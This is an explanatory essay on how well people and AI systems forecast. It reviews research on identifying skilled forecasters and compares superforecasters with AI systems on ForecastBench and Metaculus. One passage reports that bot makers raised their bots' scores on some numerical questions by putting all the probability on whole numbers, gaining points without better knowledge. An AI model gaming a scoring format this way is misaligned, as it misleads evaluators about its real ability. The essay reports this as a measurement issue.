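Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, argues that almost everyone, including himself, has underestimated AI progress since early 2025. He says superforecasters and the public did worst, and experts did somewhat better. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best system had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

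Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet Todd cites an estimate that overall progress has been only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

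The largest error may have been in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published what appears to be a solution to one of them, although mathematicians may take years to validate it. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and that forecast would have a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

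These examples overstate the bias because forecasts that are too low are exposed first. A forecast for the end of 2026 is proven too low as soon as a system passes the predicted score, but it can't be proven too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He also says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment so far.

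The AI Digest survey is a better test of whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, because all its numerical questions have resolved. Forecasts were clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, clearly too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and about right on the other two. The underestimates were larger, but the pattern was less consistent than the panel's early results alone would suggest.

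Todd suggests two reasons for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. An advance that raises a system's score from 2% to 4% may be comparable to one that raises it from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. People who think in percentage points will therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks where AI scores are still low.

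A forecaster who knew about these past errors would still have trouble correcting for them. Adding 10 points to each of the AI Digest crowd's four percentage forecasts for benchmarks would have reduced the average error only from 10.1 to 9.8 points, because it would have reduced the error on Cybench and OSWorld but increased it on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Doubling the revenue forecast would have worked much better, giving $32 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. But that rule comes from a single year of unusually fast growth, and applying it to Todd's forecast for 2026 would give $450 billion.

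## How can good forecasters be identified before the answers are known?

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) note in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that people's past accuracy is the best guide to how well they will forecast. But nobody has a track record on questions about 2050 or 2100, and new forecasters have no track record at all. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of skill they can measure immediately. The most useful so far are reasoning tests and the distance between a person's forecasts and the crowd's.

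### Is forecasting skill stable?

Looking for good forecasters only makes sense if some people are reliably better than others. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, checked this with 515 people who had worked alone in the Good Judgment Project. They split each person's questions into two random halves and compared the Brier scores, standardised within each question. The correlation between the halves was 0.74, so accuracy on one half accounted for about 55% (0.74²) of the variance in accuracy on the other.

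Skill looked less stable from one season to the next. The correlation between people's leaderboard ranks was 0.37 for the second and third seasons and 0.44 for the third and fourth. At a correlation of 0.45, a forecaster who finished two standard deviations above average, roughly in the top 2%, could expect to finish about 0.9 standard deviations above average the next time, near the 82nd percentile. Rankings by earnings in the project's prediction markets were even less stable, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.18.

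Persistent differences in accuracy are probably due in part to effort. The accuracy of people's last forecast on each question was more consistent across the two halves (0.83) than that of their first (0.68). Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that last forecasts also reflect how diligently people update, which is a stable habit.

In the later IARPA tournament, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 for 326 volunteers and 0.54 for 547 paid online workers. Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts is more relevant to long-range AI forecasts. Experts who were well calibrated on short-range questions tended to be well calibrated on long-range ones (a correlation of 0.53), and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. Skill also carried over from an expert's own field to other fields, though less strongly (0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination).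 However, even Tetlock's long-range questions had answers he could check, so his results are only weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

### What can be measured in advance

Most of what appears on a CV does not help identify good forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project data, the size of a person's errors had a correlation of 0.01 with having an advanced degree and 0.00 with rating oneself an expert on the question. Knowledge of politics helped slightly (0.10). A combined score on four reasoning tests helped more (0.27), and the two tests that are free to use did just as well on their own. Himmelstein and colleagues likewise found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of the later IARPA tournament.

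People's forecasting behaviour predicted their accuracy better than their descriptions of themselves did. Those who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate on other questions (0.45), as were those who updated often (0.32). Organisers can observe these habits before any question resolves, but only after watching people forecast for a while.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, led by Mark Himmelstein, have built a test of forecasting ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes it as a one-hour assessment that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions.

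A post in the newsletter Telling the Future, also titled *The forecasting proficiency test* and written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, explains several of the tasks. One tests for "denominator neglect", the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as more than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. Another asks people to revise a probability given new information, and others ask them to extend patterns or apply decision rules. For the forecasting questions, the researchers compare each answer with a bank of earlier forecasts, so people can take the test without joining a tournament. Those questions still take a month or more to resolve.

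Merkle and colleagues used data from the same project to work out which reasoning tasks predict forecasting accuracy well enough to justify the time they take. In the pilot study of 170 people, the full set of tasks took about 103 minutes. People's average score on it had a correlation of 0.70 with their forecasting accuracy, measured by the S-score (the quantile loss). The correlation was 0.61 for a selection of tasks that took 17 minutes and 0.67 for one that took 38 minutes. In a second study, 1,194 people forecast 36 quantities, and the correlation for the full set was about 0.67.

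These correlations are far higher than the 0.27 from the Good Judgment Project, and there are several possible reasons. Merkle and colleagues used many more tests, and all their questions involved predicting a series of numbers, such as a price over time, which is close to what some of the tests measure. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and reasoning scores predict accuracy less well in a group whose members all reason well. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the extreme example of a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140, in which IQ would barely predict accuracy. The same could happen in a panel of AI researchers.

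*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the assessment explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. If we used test scores to guess each person's accuracy, our squared error would be three quarters lower than if we guessed the group's average for everyone. The 75% describes differences between people, not how often high scorers are right or how much of what happens in the world is predictable.

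No test can predict the luck in a forecaster's score, so a figure as high as 75% requires a measure of accuracy that luck barely affects, or a statistical correction for luck. The figure also depends on the forecasting questions. The newsletter gives lower figures, apparently from an earlier version of the work, of over 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. Only the reasoning tasks give a result before any answers are known, so the 40% is the fairer guide to how well the test can identify good forecasters on the day they take it.

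People in the top 20% on the test forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a recruiter who invited only the top quarter would miss the other third. According to the newsletter, the test is better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the reasoning tasks also gave more information about weaker forecasters than about stronger ones.

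### Scoring people against the crowd

Another approach uses the forecasts themselves. Since the crowd's aggregate forecast usually beats most of the people in it, researchers can treat it as a stand-in for the answer and score each person against it. The result is known as a proxy score. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, compare two versions. Let f be a person's probability for each possible outcome and c the crowd's:

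> Distance score = Σ (f − c)²
>
> Expected Brier score = Σ c × (the person's Brier score if that outcome happens)

The distance score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the crowd's. The expected Brier score is the score the forecaster would get on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. Both scores sum over every outcome, so the Brier scores here run from 0 to 2.

Himmelstein illustrated this with his own dissertation. He gave himself a 15% chance of finishing before the end of 2022, and an imagined crowd of experts gave him 25%. His distance score is (0.15 − 0.25)² + (0.85 − 0.75)² = 0.02. His Brier score would be 1.445 if he finished in time and 0.045 if he didn't. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395. The table compares this forecast with two others.

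| Forecast of finishing in time | Distance score | Expected Brier score | Brier score if he finishes | Brier score if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (same as the crowd) | 0 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 15% | 0.02 | 0.395 | 1.445 | 0.045 |
| 0% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The two proxy scores always differ by 0.375 in this example. The expected Brier score is the distance score plus an uncertainty term, which here depends only on the crowd. This follows from the algebra that makes the Brier score proper. So the two scores rank people identically if everyone answers the same questions at the same time. They can rank people differently when some have chosen questions on which the crowd was less certain.

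The table also shows that a proxy score can rank the most accurate forecaster last. The person who said 0% has the worst proxy score of the three, but would have a perfect Brier score if Himmelstein failed to finish in time.

The distance here is squared. Atanasov and Himmelstein also square the distance from the crowd, but they use absolute distance to measure how far a person moves from one forecast to the next and how far their first forecast is from an even split, such as 50%. Absolute distance from the crowd would also be safe, because a person gets the best score by matching the crowd. Using expected absolute distance from the outcome, however, would reward exaggeration again.

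### Paying people to predict other people's forecasts

Organisers can also ask forecasters to predict another group's forecast and pay them for getting close, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for questions that nobody can settle in time to pay forecasters. As Atanasov and Himmelstein describe it, each person gives one set of estimates, aimed at the consensus of their peers or of a separate group with a good record, and their score is the squared distance from that consensus.

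Suppose the question is whether an AI system will cause some disaster by 2100, and the other group consists of careful forecasters who have read the same evidence. A participant who can't talk to them has to judge what careful people would conclude from that evidence, which gives her a reason to work hard on a question whose answer she will never see. But if she thinks the risk is 20% and expects the others to say 5%, the payment rewards her for saying 5%, so her answer reflects what she expects of the other group more than what she believes about the risk.

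Another option is to ask people to forecast both the event and other people's forecasts of it. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, by Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, participants made their own forecast and then predicted what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. They could then revise their own forecast, and they chose the forecast they thought was most accurate. People who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to forecast the events well.

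A forecaster who says 30% but expects superforecasters to say 10% should move towards 10% if she believes they are more accurate than she is. If she has good reasons to stay at 30%, she should ask why superforecasters wouldn't have thought of them. Helmer and colleagues found that people who recognised that their own forecast should be the most accurate of the set tended to be more accurate. They also found some evidence that the exercise improved people's forecasts.

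### Did these scores track real accuracy?

Himmelstein and colleagues tested the proxy scores on 175 people who forecast the same 11 events in five rounds, three weeks apart. The events included the 2020 US presidential election, the price of Bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases. Atanasov and Himmelstein ran a similar test with the 515 people from the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how strongly each proxy score correlated with people's Brier scores.

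| Measure | Accuracy on the same questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance score, 175 people | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Expected Brier score, 175 people | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Distance score, Good Judgment Project | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Distance score from first forecasts only, Good Judgment Project | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Past Brier score, Good Judgment Project | | 0.74 |

The last column is the better test of skill, because some of the correlation on the same questions is automatic. Whenever the crowd is right, anyone close to it is right too. A proxy score from the Good Judgment Project had most of a real track record's power to predict accuracy on other questions, although it was calculated without any answers. Even when people's accuracy on half of the questions was known, their proxy scores on the other half improved predictions of how well they would do there.

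In an earlier test, Witkowski and colleagues compared the proxy scores of pairs of forecasters on 30 questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on a separate set of questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random.

Himmelstein and colleagues also tested using the scores to choose forecasters. In each round, they picked the person with the best expected Brier score so far. That person forecast about as well as the average of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first every time, which might have been luck, so the researchers also drew people at random from the top 50. They still did better than people drawn from the whole sample, mainly because they made fewer large errors. The selected groups were no more accurate than the full crowd, but they needed far fewer members.

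Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the most accurate people in the Good Judgment Project started with forecasts close to the crowd's but were somewhat more confident than others. This fits the earlier finding that averaged probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. The researchers warn that confidence might have added little if they had pushed the crowd's forecast further towards 0% or 100% before measuring distances from it.

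### The trouble with rewarding agreement

A score based on closeness to the crowd penalises anyone who knows something the crowd doesn't. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by July 2025. Measured against that forecast, a participant who also said 2.3% would have a perfect distance score of 0, and one who said 50% would have 0.455. AI systems did reach gold-medal level, so the two participants' Brier scores would have been 1.91 and 0.50 respectively. The proxy score would have ranked them in the wrong order, and a researcher would have had no sign of the error for nearly three years.

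Proxy scores can work even if the crowd is wrong about some questions. If the crowd's errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the errors of the person being scored, they add about the same amount to everyone's distance score, so better forecasters will still get better scores over many questions. But if the crowd is always 10 points too low, a forecaster who is also always 10 points too low will have the best expected distance score, and asking more questions will only make that result more certain.

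One response is to choose a better reference. Atanasov and Himmelstein used an ordinary crowd and did not try to find the best formula for combining its forecasts, so they regard their results as conservative. A reference crowd of superforecasters might do better on politics, but it would have done worse on the Olympiad question. Liu and colleagues developed "surrogate scoring", which assumes that the crowd is biased and tries to estimate and correct the bias. On 14 datasets, surrogate scores correlated slightly better with accuracy than plain proxy scores did.

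In another method, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how everyone else will answer. Researchers then give extra weight to answers that are more popular than people predicted. If 30% of a group choose an answer and the group had predicted that only 10% would, some members may know something that the rest don't. The method has improved accuracy on questions where the obvious answer is wrong, but it wouldn't help if nobody in the group had the missing information.

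Himmelstein and colleagues found that proxy scores separated poor forecasters from the rest better than they separated good from excellent. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that scoring people by their closeness to the consensus may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, and recommend combining it with other measures. An organiser could safely use closeness to the consensus to give less weight to careless answers, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether a dissenter is right.

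Participants in the Good Judgment Project saw their real Brier scores and competed on them, and researchers calculated the proxy scores afterwards. If forecasters knew they would be judged by their distance from the crowd, they would have a reason to copy it. The correlations in the table might not hold then, because copying takes no skill.

### Do better forecasters expect less risk from AI?

Atanasov and Himmelstein considered how organisers might find skilled forecasters in a public tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting up to a hundred years. They expected comparisons with other people's forecasts to be the most useful measure, because few answers would be available. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a contest of this kind, and it has now produced evidence both from these comparisons and from scoring forecasts against known answers.

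In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants best at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. If this ability indicates forecasting skill, as it did in the studies of politics and economics, the result is some evidence for the lower estimates.

Other things can produce the same result, however. People often assume that others think as they do, and the tournament's most worried participants did overestimate how worried everyone else was. Suppose the group's median estimate of extinction risk is 1%, and each person guesses a number halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 21% will guess 11% and be off by ten percentage points. Someone whose own estimate is 0% will guess 0.5% and be off by half a point. Both made the same mistake, but an estimate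 below the median can be at most one point away from it, so the error it causes is small. If errors are measured in percentage points, people with low estimates will look better at predicting others' estimates even if everyone is equally skilled.

The result also depended on who else took part. If most of the other participants had thought the risk was 20%, the forecasters with high estimates would have found it easier to predict what the others would say.

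Accuracy on real questions avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate participants' estimates were neither consistently lower nor consistently higher than those of the least accurate, although the earlier result might have suggested they would be lower.

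This is evidence that neither the worried nor the unworried are much better forecasters, but it can't rule out a modest difference. With 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores also pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in those scores was luck, a real correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only about 0.14, which the researchers could easily have missed.

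The mix of questions could also hide a connection between forecasters' accuracy and their views on risk. People who expect rapid technological change may, like the experts, have scored better on AI questions but worse on climate technology questions, and these differences could cancel out overall.

Even a precisely measured correlation of zero would mean only that forecasting skill over two or three years gives no reason to prefer one long-run risk estimate to another, so 0.1% and 25% would both remain possible. The correlation may also differ over longer periods. The institute plans to compare accuracy on the questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, which should show whether the people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eight or twenty-eight.

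## What do the scores show when AI systems forecast alongside people?

In 2024, the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than AI systems on questions about current events. By late 2026, neither of the two main contests between them showed a reliable difference in accuracy.

### How ForecastBench compares people with AI systems

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The systems forecast before anyone knows the answers, so the answers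 can't be in their training data.

The human baseline is fixed. According to Dominus, it is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered a single round of questions on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. ForecastBench gives the two kinds equal weight, so half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on the 57 market questions.

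Developers can enter their own systems in the main ranking, and these systems are allowed to search the web or combine several models. The organisers wait 50 days before ranking a new system, so that enough of its questions have resolved.

### How the gap closed

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI system, GPT-4.5. They adjusted the scores for difficulty because the superforecasters and the newer AI systems had answered different questions. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year. The best AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95%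 interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. Two outside entries were tied for best AI system. The AI company xAI averaged eight forecasts from a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, which had web search and other tools. The forecasting company Cassi combined forecasts from two OpenAI models and had another model review the reasoning.

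In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them, with a p-value of 0.41, and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In early results for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

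If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The gap is therefore no evidence of a real difference. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16, so luck would produce gaps at least as large as theirs about one time in six or seven.

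With few enough questions, a test would fail to find a difference between almost any two forecasters, so a high p-value isn't evidence that they are equal. Nor does a p-value of 0.41 mean there is a 41% chance that they are equal.

Dominus reports that, on market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market price, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system was 0.0220 better, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Cassi leads by 0.0047, but a rough calculation from those intervals suggests the true difference could be anything from a superforecaster lead of 0.020 to a Cassi lead of 0.029. The data are therefore consistent with equality, but also with a human lead as large as the overall gap of October 2025.

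To argue that AI systems and people forecast equally well, the organisers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.005, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. On market questions, that would require more than twenty times as many resolved questions for both sides. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

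Metaculus runs a contest, now called FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. The people are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site and the clarity of their explanations. The AI systems are "bots", programs that submit forecasts automatically. Many of their makers are students and hobbyists.

In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of these. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus picked a team of the ten best bots by their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the shared questions.

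Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts and compared the combined forecasts using its head-to-head score, which is based on the logarithmic score. A negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the right answer a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
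|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros came out ahead in all six seasons, but chance could easily explain their lead in the last two. Metaculus reports the results up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, adds the summer results. The last interval in the table is a rough estimate based on the summer p-value of 0.935.

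The bots showed no sign of catching up over the first four seasons, although ForecastBench recorded steady gains by AI systems in the same period. The intervals for those seasons are so wide that gradual improvement could have gone unnoticed. The spring interval is much narrower despite a similar number of questions, probably because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike.

Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In the summer contest, bots finished first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These rankings are weaker evidence than the team comparison because the Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds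 of entrants. Only four of the ten people and bots with the best spring results were in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings.

### How the design can change the winner

ForecastBench's comparison is reliable only if its adjustment for question difficulty is right. Metaculus doesn't need this adjustment, but its comparison uses only about a hundred shared questions a season, so luck can easily decide the result.

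ForecastBench and Metaculus also use different kinds of questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Most capable forecasters will give similar answers to those, so it is hard to tell which forecasters are better. Metaculus includes numerical and multiple-choice questions. In spring 2026 the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones. A year earlier it had trailed on all three. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones, so these differences may be luck.

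On numerical questions, how forecasters enter their answers can affect their scores as much as their skill does. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers had to be whole numbers, and had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores without any better knowledge of the outcome. A person drawing a curve on a screen can't easily do the same, so Metaculus changed the format of those questions. Its software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst mistakes.

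In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot on the shared questions, even though the Pro and bot teams were nearly level. In summer, four of the ten did. The Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of working together. Combining forecasts helped the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But a bigger bot team isn't necessarily better. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, because the weak bots made its forecasts worse.

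The Pros' lead over the bots in spring looks real by the share of questions won, but by the average head-to-head score it could easily be luck. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, the Pros would do that well less than 1% of the time. The two measures can disagree because many of the bots' wins were larger. For example, if the Pros say 97% and the bots 94% on an event that happens, the Pros gain about 3 points. If the bots say 70% and the Pros 60% on another event that happens, the bots gain about 15 points, which cancels about five wins like the Pros' 3-point one.

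Metaculus's scores also can't be converted into Brier scores at a fixed rate. A head-to-head score of −20 could mean that the Pros gave the right answer 70% and the bots 57%, a difference of about 0.09 on the Brier score. It could also mean that the Pros gave it 5% and the bots 4.1%, a difference of less than 0.02. A gap that looks large on Metaculus and one that looks small on ForecastBench may therefore reflect similar differences in skill.

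### Is the human baseline unfair, and to whom?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the institute's July announcement, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections still need an answer.

On market questions, the superforecasters' margin over 2024 prices is compared with newer AI systems' margin over later prices. An AI system with the same margin is better than the superforecasters were if markets have become more accurate since 2024, and worse if they have become less accurate. AI companies say their systems now trade successfully on prediction markets, which might make prices more accurate. In that case, the 2024 baseline would understate what AI can do. Nobody has measured this, so the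 baseline's age makes the comparison more uncertain without clearly favouring either side.

Only new human forecasts can settle the matter. As of early December, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published results from the superforecaster round it planned for autumn 2026, when it also planned to add questions asking for quantile forecasts. Good Judgment argues that a round like the last one would only "reset the clock", and proposes a contest in which people update their forecasts and decision-makers suggest the questions.

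The objection about working alone has better support, because the Good Judgment Project's randomised experiments found that teams beat individuals. But the baseline is a median of many people's forecasts, so it includes the benefit of averaging, though not of discussion. A reader of the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues objected instead that comparing a crowd's median with one AI model was unfair to the AI, and suggested comparing a single model with a single superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd.

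That complaint was fair when the leading system was GPT-4.5 answering a simple prompt. It applies much less to the 2026 leaders, since xAI averaged eight forecasts and Cassi combined several models. The Metaculus contest, in which ten Pros discussed live questions, is the closest to what Good Judgment wants. The Pros' lead over the bots had almost disappeared by 2026.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster raises another objection, that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. This is a good reason to doubt a single narrow win, such as Cassi's on market questions. It is a weaker explanation for 17 entries ranking above the superforecasters on dataset questions. But those entries don't count as 17 separate successes, because they answered similar questions and some probably relied on the same underlying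 models.

### Are the AI systems copying the market?

In its main ranking, ForecastBench gives competitors the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price, so its score largely reflected other people's forecasts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices, and half were within 0.5 percentage points of them.

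Dominus measured how much seeing the price improves forecasts, using models the institute ran on the same questions with and without it. On the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on average. Of 527 AI and human entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

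The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating it, with scores of 75.6 and 76.6. Copying the market price can't explain scores that high, because a system that looked up the live price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. But Cassi's system does use the price. When its forecast differs greatly from the market's, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. In January, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". The market questions therefore test how well people and AI systems improve on a price, so they don't show who would forecast better without one.

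Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast decisions on US interest rates. The system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast was at times below 90%. A correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 compared with one of 90%. A single correct forecast of 100% is also weak evidence of skill, since an overconfident forecaster would have given the same answer.

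### Trials of AI as an assistant

People can also forecast with an AI system's help instead of competing against it. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 991 people each answered six forecasting questions and could consult a chatbot. Two groups had assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers instructed one assistant to follow superforecasters' methods and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

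People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group, measured by the size of their errors. The deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a capable model to consult, regardless of its forecasting method. However, one of the six questions strongly affected these results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

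The experiment mostly shows that people without special training forecast better with help from GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. Good Judgment says it keeps people involved in all its client work because people and AI together do best. To test that claim now, researchers would also need to score the AI system alone. If the system is already as accurate as a superforecaster, a person who overrules it could make the forecast worse.

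### What the contests say about forecasting AI progress

Only a small part of either contest concerns AI. AI is one of 17 subjects in the Metaculus contest, and the AI questions Metaculus gives as examples are about companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March 2026. ForecastBench's dataset questions draw on conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Doing well on these questions is evidence of general forecasting skill over weeks or months, but only weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a sudden advance in AI.

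The habits that help forecasters win these contests may be a disadvantage when forecasting AI progress. In the spring contest, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sound for most questions about politics or the economy, but it would have led to forecasts that were far too low on AI benchmarks in recent years.

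Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026 after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI. That summer, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, and OpenAI later apparently solved one. Some of the people interviewed see these misses as one large, correlated error that could later reverse. Others think starting from past frequencies may work badly for forecasting AI. A few years of results aren't enough to tell which view is right, because most of the misses came from the same burst of progress.

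Many forecasts of when AI would match people at forecasting were too cautious. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Systems had reached apparent parity by July, close to the straight-line projection of November 2026. Parity is a lower bar than beating the baseline, so the survey forecasts may not be as far off as they seem. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 Cup. One did, so that forecast had a Brier score of 0.72. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that AI systems probably couldn't compete with the best people a year earlier but are close now. At that earlier time, he doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting. He works with Preseen, so he too has a stake in the question.

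It is less clear whether AI systems will become much better than people at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the people work in teams. They argue that chance determines much of what happens and that good forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted. The results so far are consistent with this, since such a limit would also make the scores of the best people and systems converge. According to Astral Codex Ten, another year or two of scores should show whether AI systems level off or pull ahead.

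Comparing several AI systems' answers to the same long-range question doesn't make up for the lack of scored forecasts. Astral Codex Ten asked two systems for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The forecasts differ by only 1.2 percentage points, but that doesn't show that either is accurate. Both systems could share the same error if they learned from similar text and searched the same web.

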